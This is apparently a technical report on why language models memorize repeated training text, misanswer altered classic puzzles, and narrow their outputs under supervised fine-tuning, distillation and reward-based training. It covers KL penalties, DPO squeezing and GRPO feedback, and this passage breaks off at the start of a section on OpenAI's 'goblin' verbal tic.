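*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a 2022 finding that models produce a passage that appears ten times in the training text about a thousand times as often as one that appears once, not ten times as often. One possible reason is that small gains per token multiply over a whole passage, as they do in a loop. If the extra copies raise the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.92, the probability of a whole 50-token passage rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 65.

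In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often models recite their training text. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion weights, because its training text was public. They prompted each model with the start of a passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages the models recited rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training text. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts raised it too, from 33% with 50 tokens of prompt to 65% with 450 for the largest model.

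Some passages are easy to guess, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions must therefore have come from memorization. This leaves open whether repetition caused the memorization, since frequently copied passages, such as licence notices, may also be simpler.

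Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, addressed that problem by randomly choosing which texts to insert into a model's training data and how often, from zero to 256 times. More copies led to more memorization, and the model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. Models memorized less when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens of training data rather than 100 billion.

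Timing made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not recall them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, it recalled more than when they spread the texts throughout. Post-training comes later still, so a phrase that recurs in its examples may have an advantage over one that was common early in pretraining, though the experiment did not include post-training.

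A stock answer rarely appears in the same words each time, but a capable model can still learn from it as repetition. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on a document would change a model's weights and compared this with the change from training on a translation of it. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. Wei and colleagues also found that when biographies were repeated many times, an 8-billion-weight model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone if it had trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies.

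### Memory and copying

Training repeatedly on the same documents can make a model worse at using its context. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on text that was up to 90% repeated documents. In one case, they repeated 0.1% of the training text 100 times, so the copies made up a tenth of the text used to train a model with 800 million weights. Its predictions on new text became about as poor as those of a model half its size.

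Repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed the prediction of ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues put 11 copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* in the context and measured how well models predicted them. With only 3% repeated data, some models did no better than ones a third of their size, although on ordinary text they performed like models at most 15% smaller. In the worst cases, predictions did not improve from one copy to the next. The models' induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, also deteriorated.

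The earlier finding that models trained on repetitive text produce more loops concerns repetition within individual texts, where a model can predict the second copy of a phrase by looking back at the first. When a whole document reappears much later in training, the first copy is no longer in the context, so the model can predict the second only by storing the document in its weights.

The damage from repetition can peak and then fall as the number of copies grows. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights and kept the repeated share of the training data at 10%. The damage peaked at about 1,400 copies for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. Hernandez and colleagues had suggested that such a peak occurs because a model doesn't memorize a large set that it sees only a few times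 and needs little capacity to memorize a tiny set, but uses much of its capacity on a medium-sized one.

At its worst, the largest model did only as well as one trained on unrepeated text with two-thirds of the computation. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to six models, so it is less certain than the peak itself. In fine-tuning, however, repetition can help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same amount of computation, several passes over a small set of long reasoning examples can work better than one pass over a larger set.

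### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

To test whether models still give a memorized answer after the question changes, researchers alter a detail of a famous puzzle so that its usual answer no longer fits.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each version ten times, without letting them reason at length first.

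The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the easier, altered ones. About 91% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Every model did worse on the altered versions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least, and it got 91% right across both kinds.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made 97 well-known logic puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

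The researchers also wrote a third version of 64 of the puzzles, with the easy logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Famous puzzle (97) | Easy version (97) | Easy version (64) | New setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 49 | 55 | 63 |
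| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 75 | 80 |

Thirty-one of GPT-4o's wrong answers to the easy versions almost exactly reproduced the solution to the original. Correct answers could also contain memorized steps. For the altered chameleon puzzle, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the proof from the original and did not use the fact that two of the groups could pair off.

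*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) made 149 alterations to 25 classic puzzles and found the same confident use of old solutions among eleven models. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases altered so that the usual diagnosis is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the usual diagnosis at a rate of 60.9%, and larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this error.

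Results for newer models depend on the test. Many physics formulas hold only under certain conditions. For example, the usual formula for a pendulum's period holds only for small swings. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests whether models use familiar formulas outside those conditions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on one set of altered problems as on the originals. On another set, their scores and MiniMax-M3's fell by 12 to 32 percentage points. Switching reasoning on reduced the drop for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 from 28 points to 13, but increased it for three smaller models.

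### Recall or another mistake?

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how two kinds of edit can help distinguish recall from reasoning. The first changes a question's meaning, so a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that recalls may keep the old answer. The second changes only the wording, so a model that reasons should keep its answer, while one that recalls may fail to recognize the question. The second test is weaker for capable models, because they can recall a fact even when the question is paraphrased.

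The versions in new settings also test whether a model can do the easy reasoning at all. All nine models that Malek and colleagues tested on these versions did better than on the easy versions that resembled the famous puzzles, which suggests that the familiar text was part of the problem. But o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions, which may have been worded more clearly. For o3, the gain was 5 percentage points, or about three puzzles.

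A wrong answer may also come from a general expectation rather than a memory of one puzzle. "How is that possible?" is an odd question about a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday. A model might look for a trick because the question implies one, or assume that the user has misquoted the riddle. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) raises a similar problem with linguistics puzzles. An answer that contradicts the altered evidence can't have come from it, but may have come from the published solution or from patterns in better-known languages.

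Fascendini and colleagues therefore tested memory separately by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This suggests that the models were recalling specific riddles, although the best-known riddles may also be the ones that look most like riddles.

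The researchers' comparison with people is weaker evidence about memory. A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. But the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. People who knew the original cowboy riddle well might also answer the altered version by saying that Friday is the horse.

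The randomized insertions in *Hubble* come closest to showing that memorizing an original causes mistakes on its altered version. Some of the inserted texts were questions from WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills a blank with one of two words. Many of the questions come in pairs, with a small change to the sentence reversing the answer. Wei and colleagues found that models did worse on the partners of questions they had trained on than on entirely new questions. With only two options, each wrong answer on a partner was the right answer to the memorized question. The models were small by commercial standards and had not been through post-training, so the size of the effect may differ in assistants.

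### Closer fit, less variety

Training can also narrow a model's answers without making it memorize individual texts. If fine-tuning examples are less varied than the base model's output, the model will lose variety as it learns to match them.

Springer and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned models of several sizes for different lengths of time and with different settings. The models that gave a higher probability to fine-tuning answers held back from training also produced less varied stories. Training on more examples reduced variety further, because more answers from the same narrow source mainly help the model learn to reproduce its limited range.

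They explain this by separating the idea in an answer from the way the model expresses it. In a simplified form, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over ideas z. R is the probability of choosing an idea, and Q is the probability of a particular answer given that idea. Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve Q, for example by making its answers clearer and more helpful. But the training examples also contain a choice of ideas, so SFT changes R as well. Springer and colleagues propose a remedy that labels the ideas in the training text and leaves R alone.

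Larger models can match their fine-tuning data more closely, so they may lose more variety. Springer and colleagues tested this on released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. Asking the assistants to brainstorm first or to write several stories at once increased variety, but their stories were still less varied than those of the base models.

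The released assistants had been through preference training as well as SFT, so this comparison can't show which stage caused the loss. The results are less regular for the researchers' own models, which had only SFT. The table shows the entropy of those models' stories.

| Weights | Base model | After SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
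| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

The two larger models lost more variety than the smallest, but the largest lost slightly less than the middle one and ended with the most varied stories. Three models of similar size are too few to establish a trend. The evidence linking variety to the training data is stronger, because the researchers changed the number of topics directly.

### Learning from one or two teachers

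Developers often use other language models to write fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3 Think had two such teacher models and lost most of its variety at that stage. A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns the teacher's choice of ideas as well as its writing style. If the teacher compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, a student that matches it perfectly will do the same.

The way developers sample the teacher's answers can make this worse. If they use a temperature of 0.5, and the teacher's only other metaphor is a thief, rivers will appear in 94% of the examples. The student will then learn 94% as its ordinary probability, which builds the effect of the teacher's decoding into the student's weights. Sampling the student at 0.5 as well would raise the share of rivers to 99.6%.

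A second teacher adds variety only to the extent that its answers differ from the first's. When k teachers contribute equally, the entropy of the combined answers can exceed the teachers' average entropy by at most ln k. If two teachers each have an effective number of two metaphors, their combined number can be at most four, and only if they have no metaphors in common. If they have the same favourites in the same proportions, it stays at two. The comparisons of metaphors showed that models from different companies often share a favourite, so adding a teacher from another company may add little variety. A thousand people who each write one metaphor can provide much more, even if each person would always repeat their own.

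Asking the same teacher for more answers doesn't get around this limit. In a simplified model of training, Kazdan and colleagues estimate the number of independent examples that n texts are worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where K is the effective number of ideas in the texts, and ρ measures how similarly two texts with the same idea change the weights. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 answers that express 50 equally common ideas. For a weak student with a ρ of 0.1, they are worth about 334 independent examples. For a stronger one with a ρ of 0.5, they are worth only 91, because it learns much the same thing from each rewording.

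Kazdan and colleagues also found signs of this redundancy in 44 million documents written by language models. As they sampled more documents from a collection, each document's nearest neighbour became closer in meaning, at first at a predictable rate and then much faster. This acceleration began at about a tenth as many documents in the synthetic collection as in a collection of educational web pages. Some of that closeness may reflect a shared style.

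A direct test of the effect of the number of teachers would train three copies of one base model on the same prompts and the same number of answers, with the answers coming from one teacher for the first copy, two for the second and ten for the third. The second round of SFT on Olmo 3's Instruct route provides suggestive evidence, but it changed more than the number of sources.

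## How do rewards turn a favourite answer into almost the only one?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give each answer about as often as it appears in the examples. Training with rewards keeps raising the probability of answers that score well, however common they already are.

A favourite answer can take over because the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, may be highest when one answer has nearly all the probability. This involves no feedback, since calculating the best distribution directly, without sampling any answers, would give the same narrow result. A favourite can also take over through self-reinforcement, in which an answer gains probability because the model produced it. In this case, the objective may be equally high however probability is divided among several good answers, but training still shifts probability towards the one the model already produces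 most.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over the possible answers y. R(y) is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

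At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve J. The quantity R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this known result to compare pairs of answers. In the best distribution, the ratio of two answers' probabilities is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference between their rewards.

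Small differences in reward can therefore have very large effects. Suppose that two jokes are equally likely in the reference model, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring joke should become 2.7 times as likely as the other, or 73% against 27%. At β = 0.02, it should become 148 times as likely. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor is more than 10⁴³. At that value, the lower-scoring joke would in practice disappear, even though a gap of 0.1 may be no larger than the scoring model's error.

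Repeating the training stage has a similar effect to weakening the penalty. If developers use the trained model as the new reference and train again with the same rewards, the best distribution gains another factor of exp(R/β). Five complete rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same distribution as one at β = 0.02.

When two answers earn the same reward, exp(ΔR/β) equals one for any β, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. This is usual in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other. If the base model produces one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the optimal distribution keeps that 15 to 1 ratio. The word "collapse" in the paper's title is too strong for this case, because the objective doesn't correct or increase the base model's skew, and the only variety lost is among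 wrong answers.

A weaker penalty can even favour a rare answer if its reward is higher. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1 but the reference model produces it about a seventh as often. The rarer answer becomes the more likely one only when β, the strength of the penalty, falls below about 0.13.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping π and π_ref in the KL penalty changes the best distribution, but still never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward. Textbooks often say that the original form makes a model settle on one peak of a distribution and the swapped form makes it cover all of them, but this doesn't carry over to rewards.

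Maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and the KL penalty only opposes it, so the result depends on how carefully developers tune β. This description, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is better than the one in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which presents the penalty as a safeguard. The 2025 paper proves that the best distribution gives some probability to every answer the reference model allows. The proof is correct, since exp(R/β) is never zero, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ would satisfy it.

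### A preference for familiar text

People who compare answers rarely treat all correct ones alike, as a checker can. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that seems typical, so when answers are otherwise equally good, they tend to choose the one the base model already favours. The paper bases this hypothesis on psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have met before, and the tendency to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

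They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to typicality, which the base model's log-probability stands in for. Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This is the same operation as lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers and becomes part of the weights. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. This has the same effect on the four jokes as a temperature of 0.5, raising the favourite's probability from 70% to 94%.

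Zhang and colleagues measured α using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

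These figures are good evidence that α is positive in this dataset, but weak evidence of how much a model's answers narrow. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.03 for the whole joke. At β = 0.1, this would give an exponent of about 1.3 and raise the 70% favourite to 80%. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and raise the favourite above 99.99%. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling every reward doubles α without changing β.

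When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Some of the measured α probably reflects real helpfulness that the correctness rating didn't measure.

Typicality bias also can't directly explain narrowing that happens before preference training, which is when most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 Think happened. That model might have picked up the bias indirectly from the models that wrote its fine-tuning examples, if those models had been trained on people's preferences.

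### Pushing down an answer that was already unlikely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works without a separate scoring model. Its loss falls as the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. For example, if the preferred answer falls to half its old probability and the rejected answer to a tenth, the ratio between them grows fivefold.

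When the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Ren and Sutherland described in 2024 how it tends to go to the response the model already favours, and called this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes DPO as reducing the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same term for the fall in the preferred answer's probability, which it attributes to training that pushes down the probability of rejected answers.

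An example with a single token shows why this push can help the favourite. Suppose at some point in a rejected answer, the model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.70, two others 0.15 and 0.14, and the rejected token 0.01. With a step size of 1, an update that lowers the rejected token's log-probability reduces its logit by one minus its probability, and raises each other token's logit by that token's own probability. The favourite's logit therefore rises by 0.70, and the other two by only 0.15 and 0.14. The favourite's probability rises to 0.806, while the other two fall to 0.100 and 0.092, and the rejected token falls to 0.002.

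Rejecting an unlikely answer narrows the distribution. Here the rejected token could fall by only one percentage point, but the favourite gained almost eleven, nearly all of them from two tokens that no rater had rejected. Rejecting a likely answer has the opposite effect. If the favourite had been rejected, the same rule would have lowered its probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and spread the difference over the other tokens.

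*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model already rates poorly. It attributes the problem to a downward push that stays too strong in such cases, not to preference training itself.

The calculation leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers were single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes would cancel for every other token, and only the preferred and rejected logits would move. But real answers soon diverge, and the rejected answer's later tokens then have their own contexts, where only the downward push applies. Because all contexts share the same weights, the side effects of that downward push can spread to other answers, including the preferred one.

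In ordinary DPO, developers fix the pairs before training starts. The favourite gains probability in proportion to what it already has, as in a feedback process, but the model doesn't have to produce it during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, the model instead generates new training responses in every iteration.

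### From a small lead to a large one

In GRPO, the model samples a group of K answers to a prompt, often eight or more. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. All correct answers in a group have the same advantage.

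*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that, without a KL penalty, this objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as high as one that gives fifty correct answers equally often, so the training process determines how varied the answers become.

They describe a cycle that begins with sampling. A correct answer with probability π(y) appears on average Kπ(y) times in a group. With eight samples, an answer at 0.30 appears 2.4 times and one at 0.10 appears 0.8 times. Each appearance contributes an equal push, so the more common answer gets three times the total. For two correct answers, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

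ηA⁺K(π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage that both share. The change is positive whenever y₁ is ahead. A larger lead then produces more samples of y₁ in the next round, which increases the lead further. Once the rival's probability is far below 1/K, most groups don't contain it at all. With eight samples, an answer at 1% appears in only 8% of groups, and it gets no push in the rest.

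Suppose a model has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.40. In an exact update with a step size of 1, each logit changes by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. A's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, B's rises by 0.06, and C's falls by 0.24. The new probabilities are 0.383, 0.113 and 0.504. Both correct answers become more likely, but A goes from 3.0 to 3.4 times as likely as B.

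| Updates | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.4 times |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.126 | 0.309 | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 8.7 times |

B gains for three updates and then starts to lose. After ten, it is less likely than at the beginning, although the checker rewards it as much as A. Under a very weak KL penalty, the best distribution would put A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, with the lead still at 3.0. The growth in A's lead therefore comes from the update rule, not the objective. The update multiplies each logit's change by the answer's probability, because the model has to sample an answer before training can reinforce it. If each logit moved only by its reward minus the average reward, A and B would rise together and the lead would never change.

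In the example, a correct answer missing from the samples can gain probability in the first update, because the wrong answers' losses are larger than the correct answers' gains. A correct answer whose logit stayed still would have risen from 0.100 to about 0.107 because C had fallen. Lochab and colleagues write that a missing answer can only lose probability, but this is true only once the gains outweigh the losses. A favourite's rivals are therefore most likely to lose probability late in training, when few wrong answers remain to take it from.

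### Luck as a starting point

The exact update favours one answer over the other only if that answer starts with a higher probability. If A and B start with the same probability, the update changes both by the same amount and they stay equal. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so one answer can gain a lead by chance.

Lochab and colleagues tested this on a model with only 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it for 300 steps without a KL penalty, five times from each starting point. When one correct answer started out more likely than the others, it came to dominate in all five runs. With starting proportions of 4:2:1, the effective number of correct answers ended at about 1.2 out of 3. When all three started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run. It was the first answer in three runs and each of the others in one.

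They compare this to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. An early run of red balls makes red more likely on every later draw, so two urns that start out identical can end up with very different proportions by chance. If language models behave the same way, some of their habits may be due only to which samples were drawn in an early batch.

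In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) ask why correct approaches disappear even though the best distribution would preserve their ratio. Their toy model has 300 possible responses, including two groups that represent two correct ways of reasoning. When both groups started with equal probability, training with 8, 16 or 32 samples per step made their probabilities diverge, generally faster with fewer samples. The probabilities stayed equal in a calculation without sampling noise.

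They then followed 900 runs with a KL penalty, some of which began with one approach ahead. In 832 of them, one approach became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group of samples would contain it less than once on average. The approach recovered in the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs. The penalty pulls towards the original ratio, but at the strengths tested, 0.01 and 0.05, it was usually too weak to restore the rare approach in that time.

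The low recovery rate is more informative than the 92% rate of loss, which partly reflects the choice of threshold. With eight samples, an approach counts as rare when its probability falls below 12.5%. In the eight-sample runs with the smallest second group, that group's approach started at about 19%, so it only had to drop by about 6.5 percentage points to count as rare.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives chance a different role. It models a single round in which the base model writes a set of answers, a checker marks them, and training then finds the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength β. A correct answer that the model didn't happen to write counts as unrewarded, which gives common answers an advantage the paper calls selection bias. In eight samples, a correct answer with a probability of 0.30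 appears at least once 94% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.10 appears 57% of the time. If only the more common answer appeared, training at β = 0.1 would reduce the rarer answer's probability relative to the common one by a factor of about 22,000.

Gai and colleagues also describe a reinforcement bias, where a correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had. This is weaker than the growing lead in the table because it doesn't change the ratio between correct answers. If an answer at 0.30 gains 0.30 and one at 0.10 gains 0.10, both double and their ratio is still 3. In their model, only selection bias changes the ratios between correct answers. Lochab and colleagues, who leave out the penalty, get a growing ratio even when the model samples both answers in every round.

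In all of these theories, training can strengthen only the answers that are sampled. The theories differ on whether an existing lead grows when sampling is perfect, mostly because only some of them include a KL penalty. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the answers back to their original ratio, which exact training with the penalty would restore given enough time.

### How far the toy models carry over

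A language model's answers share weights, so reinforcing one proof can also make a related proof more likely. The toy models leave out this effect because they give each complete answer a separate logit. Lochab and colleagues partly allow for it by treating each "answer" in their theory as a group of solutions that use the same strategy, but different strategies may also share steps.

The toy models also practise on one problem for hundreds of steps. Lochab and colleagues trained a real model with 1.5 billion weights on 10,000 mathematics problems, going through them twice and sampling eight answers to each problem each time, so the model wrote only 16 answers per problem. The cycle can hardly finish on a single problem in so few answers. If it matters in practice, it must act on a tendency that the model shows across many problems, such as setting up equations instead of looking for symmetry.

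Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is hard to observe directly in large models. For their main evidence from real models, they changed GRPO to give rarer correct answers a larger share of the update, which raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in three models. This supports the idea that how the update is divided among correct answers matters. But they compare their method with ordinary GRPO, not with the models before training, so the scores don't show how much variety GRPO had removed.

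Li and colleagues compare scores before and after GRPO training for two small Qwen2.5 models on six sets of mathematics problems. Average pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 24.8% in the smaller model and from 36.7% to 37.9% in the larger. Average pass@8, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, rose by 1.2 and 0.3 points. On the school problems of GSM8K, however, pass@8 fell by 2.1 and 1.2 points. If correct approaches were disappearing as fast as in the toy model, the loss had little effect on average pass@8.

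### Many attempts with the base model

The loss may become visible only with more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), with k, the number of attempts, reaching into the hundreds and beyond. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B, several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They also tested models for programming and for questions about images.

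The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the hardest contest problems, some trained models led by nearly 30% with a single attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

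An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Training raises this to 60% for four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% for the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, but pass@128 falls from almost 100% to about 80% because the trained model almost never solves the other fifth, even in 128 attempts.

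A model that makes many attempts also has many chances to reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. On comparably hard problems from the 2024 AIME contest, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base models' success, although the AIME samples are tiny.

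Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already gave fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. During one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Distillation from a stronger model, however, could add solutions that the base model lacked. These results fit the feedback account well, since reinforcement can act only on answers that the model samples.

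Researchers at Nvidia argued the opposite in 2025. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics and code. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. They also periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would.

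Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that can solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time. If the model solves the problem reliably after training, people can call the solution new or say that training amplified a rare success. Pass@k can't settle which description is right, because a model gives almost every text some tiny probability. The difference hardly matters to someone who can make only a limited number of attempts.

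The results may not conflict. A base model trained on a lot of school mathematics can already reach an answer by many routes, so reinforcement can reduce that variety but has little to add. On an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, the model may start with almost no successes, but long training can build on the few it finds, with each improvement making further ones possible. Yue and colleagues call for longer training and for tasks with many rounds of interaction. Their models are also small by the standards of 2026, and most had fairly short training on narrow sets of problems. Their results show that RLVR can reduce the range of problems a model solves, but they don't establish that it always does.

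### Why Olmo 3 lost so little

Reinforcement learning changed the average variety of Olmo 3's answers by only a few percentage points on every training route, although the theory predicts that answers become increasingly concentrated. Its developers had left out the KL penalty, so the penalty can't have preserved the variety.

On the Think route, SFT had probably left little variety for the feedback to reduce. When nearly all of a model's correct answers already follow one approach, that approach's share can't grow much. A problem also gives GRPO-style training no signal when every answer in the group is correct, because each reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, a model that gets 93% of its attempts at a problem right will get all eight right more than half the time.

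Training had barely improved the RL-Zero models, so they might correspond to the first row or two of the table for answers A, B and C, where A's lead has hardly grown and B is still gaining. It is unclear whether longer training would have narrowed their range of answers, and the Nvidia result is a reason not to assume it would.

The averages also cover stories and summaries, and a model could settle on one way of solving equations without changing how it writes stories. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct route removed far more variety than it did on average. Embeddings may also miss a change of method, so counting the methods the model uses on its training problems at intervals during training would test more directly whether the favourites were becoming more common.

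## Can a habit pass from one model to the next?

Reinforcement learning changes only the model being trained, but developers can then train later models on its answers. OpenAI's goblins are the best-known case of a habit that may have grown this way.

### The Nerdy personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. The check found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

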